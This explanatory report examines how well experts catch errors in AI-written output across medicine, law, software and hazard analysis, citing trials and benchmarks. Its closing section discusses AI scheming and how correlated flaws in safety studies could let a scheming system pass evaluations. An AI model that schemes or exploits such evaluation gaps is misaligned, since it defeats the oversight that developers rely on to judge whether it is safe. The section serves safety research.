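| Arithmetic | Whether the store has enough absorbent for the stated size of spill | Whether that is the largest spill to prepare for |
| Internal consistency | Whether one step sends everyone outside and a later step needs someone inside | Whether the order of the steps is safe |
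| Fit with the site | Where the drains are and which door sticks | Whether fumes or liquid could reach them |
| Completeness | Whether the procedure covers every item on a trusted checklist | Which dangers the checklist itself leaves out |

The checks in the middle column require care, not knowledge of chemistry, but people often skip them. In Kim and colleagues' study, most participants never opened a source, and most accepted answers that contradicted themselves. The manager should therefore do each check separately, instead of just reading the procedure through and deciding that it seems right, and should write down the result, such as the line of the data sheet that supports step four.

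A procedure that passes these checks could still be unsafe. For example, it could lack a warning that two of the chemicals form a toxic gas when mixed, a danger that a chemist would be more likely to think of.

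## Experiments on experts reviewing model output

A chemist may know that two substances in the store form a toxic gas when mixed, but that knowledge helps only if it comes to mind while the chemist reads a well-written procedure that doesn't mention the danger. Medicine has the best trials of how often experts catch such errors. Researchers typically give physicians written cases or draft replies with some wrong advice and record how much of it they correct.

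Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with chemists, engineers, programmers or lawyers. The gap matters in law because courts already depend on this kind of review. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI. After more than 1,500 cases involving material that AI had made up, lawyers have been told to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. Williams argues that lawyers cannot judge how much to rely on the tools without evidence of how often they fail at legal work, how serious the failures are and how easily they can be detected.

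### Physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues comes closest to the situation of an expert signing off a draft. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages and could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the replies contained a serious error. One had a typing error in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

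Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. For each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians must therefore have made edits but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that someone checked the draft.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

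Only five of the 20 reviewers flagged the ketoacidosis. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses and was dangerous because it left out that diagnosis. This fits the earlier finding that physicians missed most of the omissions planted in clinical notes.

The one-third figure is rough because the study had only 20 physicians and four errors. It may also be too high for everyday work with a good model. Errors appeared in 22% of these drafts, and the researchers suspected that even this rate was low enough for the physicians' attention to slip. If a model makes a serious error once in 200 drafts, a reviewer will usually read many sound drafts before reaching a faulty one.

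In the earlier spill example, cutting the detection rate from 60% to one third lowers the review's net gain from £700 to about £170 and raises the remaining chance of a harmful error from 0.8% to 1.3%. The review is still just worth its fee, but the chemist's signature does not prove that the procedure is safe.

Reviewers can do much better when they have something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites work in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The correct version of a transcript is what the people in the room said, but a reply to a worried parent has no such original.

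### Training did not protect physicians from wrong advice

One possible remedy is to teach experts how models fail. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with physicians in Pakistan. All 44 had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

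In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians graded the answers without knowing who was in which group. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
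| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were far too large to attribute to chance. They also understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

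Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did. So some of the physicians who avoided the errors may never have read them.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians. It had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless. Practice with feedback may not be enough either. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The patients all responded alike, but the physicians struggled to learn this even though they saw the outcome of each treatment.

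Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

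These results are not a reason for physicians to avoid models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial, also in Pakistan, without planted errors. Physicians with access to a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. That difference of 28.8 percentage points is larger than the drop caused by planted errors in the other trial, although scores from separate trials are not strictly comparable.

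### Using other models to direct the expert's attention

A follow-up trial tested a different remedy, telling physicians where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. These physicians had also trained in using models, for at least ten hours according to the trial's entry on FindATrial.

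Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations, and a rating of the recommendation for each case, with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

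The traffic light has an advantage over the general disclaimers tested on lay users because it varies from case to case. A red light on one recommendation gives the physician a reason to spend more time on that one than on others. But the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The light may also work less well on errors that models make themselves. The researchers, not ChatGPT-5.1, introduced these errors, so three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. On real errors, different models often choose the same wrong answer, and the light could then be green.

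Software provides better evidence on how many real errors a second model finds. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected past bugs that people had confirmed, traced each to the code change that introduced it, and had AI agents review that change. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went into the main code, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. An agent counted as finding a bug if one of its top five comments identified it.

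The 64.2% figure is more interesting for anyone who already has a human reviewer, because these bugs had got past any earlier checks. The agent also missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so neither could replace the other. Both figures cover only bugs that somebody eventually found. The agents had more trouble with less severe bugs and with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

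A reviewing model also needs to know the rule the work should follow. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. In one set, the code looked reasonable and was wrong only by the conventions of its field. For example, an aircraft part was due for maintenance when it reached a limit on either flying hours or flight cycles, but the program waited for both. When four models reviewed such programs, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how far a reader could infer the rule from the code. Five programs are too few for a reliable average, but the range suggests giving a reviewing model the suppliers' data sheets along with the spill procedure, instead of asking whether the procedure looks right.

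A tool that finds most errors is of limited use if it also raises more false alarms than the expert can check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would investigate about five warnings to find two real errors. That workload is tolerable for a ten-page brief, since looking up a citation takes minutes. All five models struggled with the subtler errors.

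### Forming a view before reading the model's answer

The physicians in Biro's study started from a finished reply and had to find something wrong with it. Experts could instead write down their own answer first and then compare it with the model's. A physician who reads the parent's message and asks what could be wrong with the child might think of ketoacidosis before seeing a reassuring reply about stomach bugs.

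In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model much weaker than the best models of 2026. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

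Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 physicians improved and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| Before the advice | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (RSR, 64.6%). Because they gave up right answers for wrong advice about 35% of the time, well below the rate at which they adopted right advice, they could partly tell good advice from bad, unlike the invented inspector.

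But CORA's errors still made the physicians less accurate. In the 92 decisions where it was wrong, they were right in 48 (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. That final share is about the same as the share of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians caught, even though the physicians using CORA had first answered for themselves. The tasks are too different for this to show that answering first makes no difference.

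Whether a physician switched depended heavily on the citations.

| The physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA when it was right | Kept the right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians' resistance to it fell from 92% to 35%. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians often did not distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that established the answer. The same could happen with the spill procedure if a data sheet recommended rinsing exposed skin with water and a hurried reader took that as support for hosing down the floor.

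These cells are small. The 35% comes from 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. They recorded what physicians thought of the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians already convinced by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The experiment therefore shows that perceived support predicts switching, but not how much the citations caused it. It also had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

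The citations are still worth checking, however. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support in the cited passages, and on 65.8% of the others. These physicians had to judge every passage, whereas lay users often don't open a source at all. But checking the citations misled the physicians on the questions where CORA was wrong and seemed well supported.

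Pathologists who formed their own view first also sometimes followed wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an image-analysis system. Their performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

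In Chanda's experiment, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in only 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where this was possible. The first figure can look reassuring, but it is small because most decisions offered no opportunity for this mistake, so a manager choosing a reviewer needs the second kind of figure.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. They also relied more on the system when short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

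### When review makes a good answer worse

All these trials compare experts who have advice with experts who don't, or experts with good advice and experts with bad. A manager deciding whether to pay for a review has to make another comparison, between the reviewed output and the model's output left alone. The counts that give RAIR and RSR can answer this too. If only the model is right in *a* cases and only the expert in *b*, then replacing the model's answers with the expert's final ones changes the number of right answers by

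*b* × RSR − *a* × (1 − RAIR)

The first term is the number of model errors that the expert corrects, and the second is the number of right answers that the expert rejects. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians corrected 31 errors and rejected 61 right answers. They also dropped six right answers on which CORA had agreed with them, for a net loss of 36 right answers. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answers were right in 82.6%. Even if the physicians had resisted all wrong advice, they would have saved only 48 answers, fewer than the 61 right answers they rejected.

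Much of the loss came from answers whose citations looked weak. When no citation seemed to support CORA's answer and only one of the two was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians followed CORA in only 17 of those 50 cases. They had good reason to be suspicious, but CORA's poorly supported answers were still more likely to be right than their own.

This kind of loss is likely to grow as models improve. GPT-5 in the same system scored 93.0% on the larger question set from which the researchers drew their sample.

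Physicians can also make a good draft worse by editing it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and wrote a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan. Physicians with at least five years' experience then read the interview, edited the note and decided what to send. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also conducted interviews and drafted notes for the same scenarios. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

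| Who wrote the draft | Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Early-career physicians | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% |
| g-AMIE | 6.7% |

The edits to g-AMIE's drafts lowered the quality of the diagnoses in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%) and raised it in four. One common type of edit shortened the note, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses, and may have removed material that the raters valued.

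This result applies to diagnosis, where g-AMIE was strong. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of scenarios. Its plans were weaker, covering only 38.5% of the next steps that the scenarios' authors expected, according to an automatic rating. Edits did less harm to the plans than to the diagnoses, and often added an escalation, meaning a referral to more urgent care. A spill procedure is more like those plans than like a diagnosis, because it can fail by leaving out a necessary step.

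Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. But *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of image-recognition software, found a similar problem. Clinicians first diagnosed pictures of ears without the software, and in 499 of 1,300 assessments their diagnosis differed from the software's. Those who then accepted its recommendation were right 95.9% of the time, while those who rejected it were usually wrong, with 31.7% of their diagnoses correct. The rejected cases may have been harder, and the clinician and the software could both be wrong.

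### Does this argue against review?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better. In the Pakistan trial of physicians trained to use a model, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Both results fit the shortfall Vaccaro and colleagues found when they combined many experiments on people working with AI.

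Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case and comment on where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Seventy US clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then saw the AI's analysis as a second opinion.

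| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than conventional resources. The differences among the last three rows were small enough to be due to chance. An hour of a clinician's time added nothing measurable to the AI's average score, but the trial does not show that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse.

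Whether clinicians saw the AI's analysis before or after forming their own view made little difference overall, though the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9% higher. This counts against the advice to form a view first, at least when the model is usually right. It is weaker evidence about protection from errors, because Everett and colleagues did not plant any. A trial that randomised the order and also planted errors would be more informative.

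When clinicians answered first, the AI unexpectedly repeated some of their diagnoses. Clinicians in that group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matching cases where the AI had not seen a clinician's answers. Showing the model the case without the expert's answer and comparing the two afterwards would avoid this problem.

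The trial is weaker evidence against expert review in practice than its averages suggest. Each written case contained everything the AI needed, so the clinicians had no extra information about the patient. With a real patient, they could do an examination and ask more questions. The scores also average together errors that differ greatly in importance. An expert who spoils ten harmless details but removes one lethal step lowers the average score while making the plan safer.

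These results do argue against paying an expert to repeat a judgement that the model makes better, from the same information, with freedom to change whatever looks wrong. A more useful review would draw on what the model lacks and require evidence for each change. No trial has tested such a review as a whole, but for the spill procedure it might work like this:

1. Before opening the draft, the chemist walks round the store and lists the steps that any procedure must include and the chemicals that must not meet.
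2. The manager gives a second model the draft and the data sheets, without the chemist's list, and asks what is wrong or missing.
3. The chemist compares the draft with both lists and looks up every difference in the data sheets or asks the supplier.
4. The chemist changes a step only after writing down the evidence, which makes it harder to replace a right step with a wrong one.

The list made in advance mainly protects against omissions, since it gives the chemist something to compare the draft with. The written evidence protects against bad edits. Neither helps if the chemist and both models share a mistaken belief that the data sheets do not correct.

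The manager can also measure how well the chemist reviews by planting errors in a few practice procedures that will never go on the wall. If the chemist finds four of twelve errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is a third, but the true rate could be from about 10% to 65%. Some of the planted errors should be missing steps. Some of the practice procedures should have no errors, to show how often the chemist makes a good procedure worse.

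## Safety analyses and safety plans written by models and graded by experts

Safety engineers use *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways a system or activity could cause harm. A chemist who lists the store's dangers before opening a draft is doing this informally. Since 2023, researchers have asked models to help with these analyses or to write them, and have had specialists grade the results.

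In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a design one section at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each combination describes a departure from the design, and the team asks what could cause it, what harm would follow and what would prevent that harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a diagram of which people or devices control each part of the system. Analysts then look for *unsafe control actions*, such as a command that could lead to harm because it comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or never comes.

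Suppose the chemical store has a pump that fills an acid tank and a controller that runs an extractor fan. The two methods might produce entries like these:

| Method | Prompt | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | More flow | Acid enters the tank faster than planned and overflows |
| HAZOP | Reverse flow | Acid runs back towards the delivery lorry when the pump stops |
| STPA | Command not given | The controller never starts the fan, and fumes build up |
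| STPA | Command stopped too soon | The fan switches off while there is still vapour in the room |

Both methods begin as structured brainstorming and end as a document that people rely on. A team can discard a silly suggestion about reverse flow during the meeting, but if a danger is missing from the finished worksheet, no one may ever add a valve or an alarm for it. Guide words reduce that risk because the team uses them to ask about every departure in turn, though the team may still fail to think of the right answer.

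### Useful ideas and errors in the same answer

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) proposed "co-hazard analysis", in which an analyst describes a system to a model, asks it about possible dangers and evaluates the answers. They tried this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on three versions of a water heater. Each of their 78 questions combined a command, an STPA guide phrase and a dangerous event. For example, they asked whether switching on the heater too early could heat the outgoing water above 90°C.

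Diemert and Weber, who both had experience with STPA, marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with something wrong | Share of words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |

Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained something wrong, so at least 18 contained both. An analyst therefore could not just separate the answers into good and bad. In one, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inlet valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the valve had no effect on the temperature. An analyst who believed this might never ask what happens if the valve stays shut while the heater is on.

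Diemert and Weber argue that a model can be a useful partner without always being right. A wrong answer may reveal something missing from the description of the system, and they found that reading ChatGPT's reasons often gave them ideas of their own. This is a fair defence of brainstorming by two experienced analysts, but it gives little reassurance to a manager who has never done an STPA and would have to recognise which 36% of the words were wrong.

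The experiment did not measure omissions, because the researchers supplied every question. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT volunteered other dangers, such as the water freezing, until the researchers added a sentence telling it that there were no other dangerous events. This made the answers easier to grade, but it also stopped ChatGPT from volunteering dangers, which would be its most valuable behaviour in a real brainstorming session.

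Another early test, *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues, 2023), examined advice to the public. Specialists in nine subjects, including phone use while driving, falls among older people and burnout, questioned ChatGPT 3.5 as a member of the public might, then compared its answers with research and official guidance. They did not count errors, but concluded that relying on ChatGPT for safety advice carried significant risks and that experts should verify the answers.

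Some of ChatGPT's advice was sound. It correctly identified children under five as the age group most likely to drown, and said that it is safe to ask a distressed colleague about suicidal thoughts. Its advice on crowd crushes was much worse. It defined a crush accurately, but told people caught in one to stay upright and keep moving forward. People in a real crush are packed too tightly to control their movement, and the specialists knew of no evidence for moving forward, which they thought might be dangerous. ChatGPT also did not explain how to recognise that a crowd was becoming too dense and leave in time, or suggest climbing out.

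ChatGPT was therefore better at describing this danger than at telling people what to do about it. Later models had the same weakness in the Oxford study of medical advice.

The specialists' verdict would be more informative with a comparison, such as answers to the same questions from a safety officer or a leaflet. The specialists knew they were judging ChatGPT, and some of their standards were demanding. One complaint was that ChatGPT confidently called it unsafe to use a phone at a red light, when researchers still disagree about whether it is. Other complaints matter more in practice. For example, the advice on drowning covered fences round swimming pools, but in low-income countries most children who drown do so in open water near home.

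### Listing failures and scoring them

Product safety specialists often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a product could fail and score each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which helps a company decide what to fix first.

In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams used ChatGPT 3.5 to write safety analyses, precautions and advice for *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025). Thirteen product safety experts provided 24 assessments, covering fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds and dry-erase boards.

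| Part of ChatGPT's output | Assessments of "good" or better |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the list of failures | 79% |
| Accuracy of the list of failures | 71% |
| Completeness of the precautions | 71% |
| Advice to users | 67% |
| Advice to designers | 54% |
| Severity scores | 46% |
| Advice to regulators | 42% |
| Scores for difficulty of detection | 35% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% |

The experts thought much more of the lists than of the scores. One reason may be that reviewers can easily cross out bad items on a list, such as ChatGPT's suggestions to build eye protection into a hammer and to keep fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. With a likelihood score of 6, a reviewer has nothing to examine unless the model also supplies the injury data behind it, and the experts complained that it did not.

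A wrong score can also lead a company to fix the wrong failure first, even if the list of failures stays the same. Suppose a failure deserves scores of 9, 2 and 3, which multiply to a risk priority number of 54. If the model gives it a likelihood of 6 instead of 2, the number becomes 162, and the failure moves ahead of a more urgent one with a number of 120.

Even a list that most experts call good can have a dangerous gap. One expert pointed out that the list of failures for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a major part that needs regular inspection by an outside firm. A buyer who used the list to plan maintenance would have missed it.

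Collier and colleagues conclude that models are best suited to open-ended tasks, such as identifying hazards and precautions, and are less reliable at numerical assessment. They also gave the same requests to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each listed some failures that the others had missed. Combining the lists covered more failures, but merging them by hand took a lot of work.

The experts had no human-written analysis for comparison, and the model, ChatGPT 3.5, is now very old. It also calculated that a person 150 cm tall standing on a 3 cm strawberry would be 153 cm tall. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to current models. The advantage of lists over unsupported numbers should last longer, because it depends partly on what a reviewer can check.

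### Writing the whole analysis

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, made a different kind of mistake. In *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025), researchers at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, asked it for a human reliability analysis, which examines how operators might fail during an accident, in this case a leak in a nuclear power station's steam generator. Claude first wrote two versions of the accident, one simple and one with several equipment failures, and then analysed both using IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

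Claude described realistic accidents without any plant documents. It included the right instruments, plausible emergency procedures and a stuck valve that operators could recognise by its sound, although some of its pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. Two experts in the analysis method then reviewed the work and found that it did not follow the method.

Claude omitted some required steps, including the narrative of the accident, the timeline and the analysis of the operators' tasks. It also listed six possible operator failures, several of which the experts would have combined. They normally treat cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as one task, because each affects the other, and they regarded two more of the listed failures as part of that task. Claude also used terms that did not belong to the method and concluded which failures were "dominant" before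 anyone had calculated a probability.

Hildebrandt and Arigi do not report how many items were right or wrong, so their study provides no error rate. They judged the analysis unsuitable for safety-critical use, but thought that models could help with scenarios, initial brainstorming and documentation. Their test was also harder than necessary. They describe giving Claude its own scenarios and an instruction to use the method, but do not mention giving it the manual. A model that could consult the manual might well have included the missing steps. They propose something similar, a structured database of methods and plant systems that software could use to check the model's output.

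A non-specialist could easily have missed the errors. The accurate description of valves and alarms might reassure a manager, who would not know that the timeline should have come before the list of operator failures. The experts found the omissions by comparing the analysis with the steps that the method requires, which made up much of their review.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same diagram of pipes and instruments, and each model wrote complete HAZOP worksheets without human help. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

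A similarity score can be misleading because "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" use almost the same words but describe opposite failures. Buyers of an automated HAZOP tool should therefore ask what share of its scenarios experts accepted and how many of the experts' scenarios it missed.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the reported rates, about 7 to 13 of them would have been valid. Those scenarios may be useful as a list of ideas, since generating a list costs almost nothing (about one US cent with Llama), but not as a finished worksheet. Lee and colleagues also see the models as assistants.

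### Precautions that depend on people

The safeguards in those worksheets also relied heavily on procedures, such as telling an operator to check a gauge, with too little variety in other kinds of protection. Unlike a relief valve, which opens automatically, a procedure works only if someone remembers it and carries it out correctly.

Product safety specialists rank removing a danger through design above adding a guard, and adding a guard above warning or training the user. Several experts in Collier's study thought ChatGPT put too much responsibility on the user. Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues made a similar criticism of the advice they received. For instance, ChatGPT told people with asthma how to avoid traffic fumes but did not mention pressing governments to reduce them.

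The pattern isn't universal. When Collier and colleagues classified ChatGPT's 114 suggested precautions, 63 would have removed the danger, 17 were guards and 34 were warnings or training. The low number of guards may reflect the products, since some, such as a dry-erase board, are hard to fit with one. Still, the manager could ask whether each precaution in a model's plan would work if nobody remembered it. For an acid tank, the manager might then add an automatic shut-off as well as a sign.

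The same STPA questions can be asked about how people use the model. The manager's approval of a worksheet is a control action. It is unsafe if the worksheet has a wrong entry or a gap. It comes too early if nobody has walked round the store yet, and lasts too long if it still stands after the store takes in a new chemical. Withholding approval can also be unsafe if staff keep using an older, worse worksheet. Each failure suggests a precaution, such as making approval expire whenever the list of chemicals changes.

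### Tests of laboratory safety

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have also built standard tests. LabSafety Bench has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which models must identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. None of the 19 earlier models tested on it scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

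*LabOPBench* (2026), a newer test from October, covers a wider range of laboratory work. The table shows both of its scores for each model.

| Model | Experiment safety (21 items) | Experiment planning (46 items) | Experiment notes (14 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% / 50.8% | 50.4% / 49.6% | 61.9% / 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.3% / 40.5% | 54.7% / 54.7% | 85.7% / 86.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 42.9% / 44.4% | 49.3% / 48.6% | 65.5% / 71.4% |
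| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4% / 27.0% | 41.7% / 43.1% | 64.3% / 64.3% |

All four did worst or nearly worst on safety and best on notes. The two tests use different questions, so these figures do not show that newer models know less about hazards than the earlier ones. With only 21 safety items, a score of 50% could easily be 20 points too high or too low. But the results give no reason to think the models of early 2026 had made laboratory safety review unnecessary.

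Multiple-choice tests may overstate what a model can do in a real laboratory. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tested 33 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, found that multiple-choice safety scores poorly predicted safety in laboratory settings. One difficulty is that some hazards, such as transparent glassware, are hard to see. A multiple-choice question also names the danger among its options, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas the manager of a chemical store needs a model that will raise the danger without a hint.

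### Why errors in AI safety research may get past reviewers

Some safety plans concern AI itself. A leading proposal for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on *alignment*, or getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Each generation of agents would help produce the evidence that the next is safe to release. People would rely on the resulting assessment when deciding whether to go ahead, as they do with a HAZOP worksheet.

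*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. Their argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard for a good answer and which people misjudge in systematic ways.

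One such task is deciding what a test result means. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must judge how well a good score predicts what a more capable system will do in the real world. Nobody can check that judgement the way a reader can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

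Another is combining evidence from studies that share a weakness. In an invented example, ten studies find no sign that a new system is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. The chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, a safe system would pass every study, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, passing all ten lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming system pass every one, the chance of scheming is about 9%, even if the individual studies contain no other mistakes.

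People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a system that it is being tested. Agents that share training data may make related errors across many papers, and the volume of papers may leave reviewers too little time for each. Eventually, some arguments may be too complex for any person to follow.

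In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here that might not happen until after a dangerous system has been released. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably from the start, and that training them directly on human feedback will not achieve this because reviewers would reward some of the errors.

They see two possible solutions, both unfinished. Researchers could train agents on related tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need a way to confirm that it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts for people to check. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, though, and no existing method is good at recombining parts whose errors are related.

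This is an argument about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers miss. Other evidence supports some of its steps. For example, physicians in Biro's study missed faulty drafts, and models from different companies make some of the same errors.

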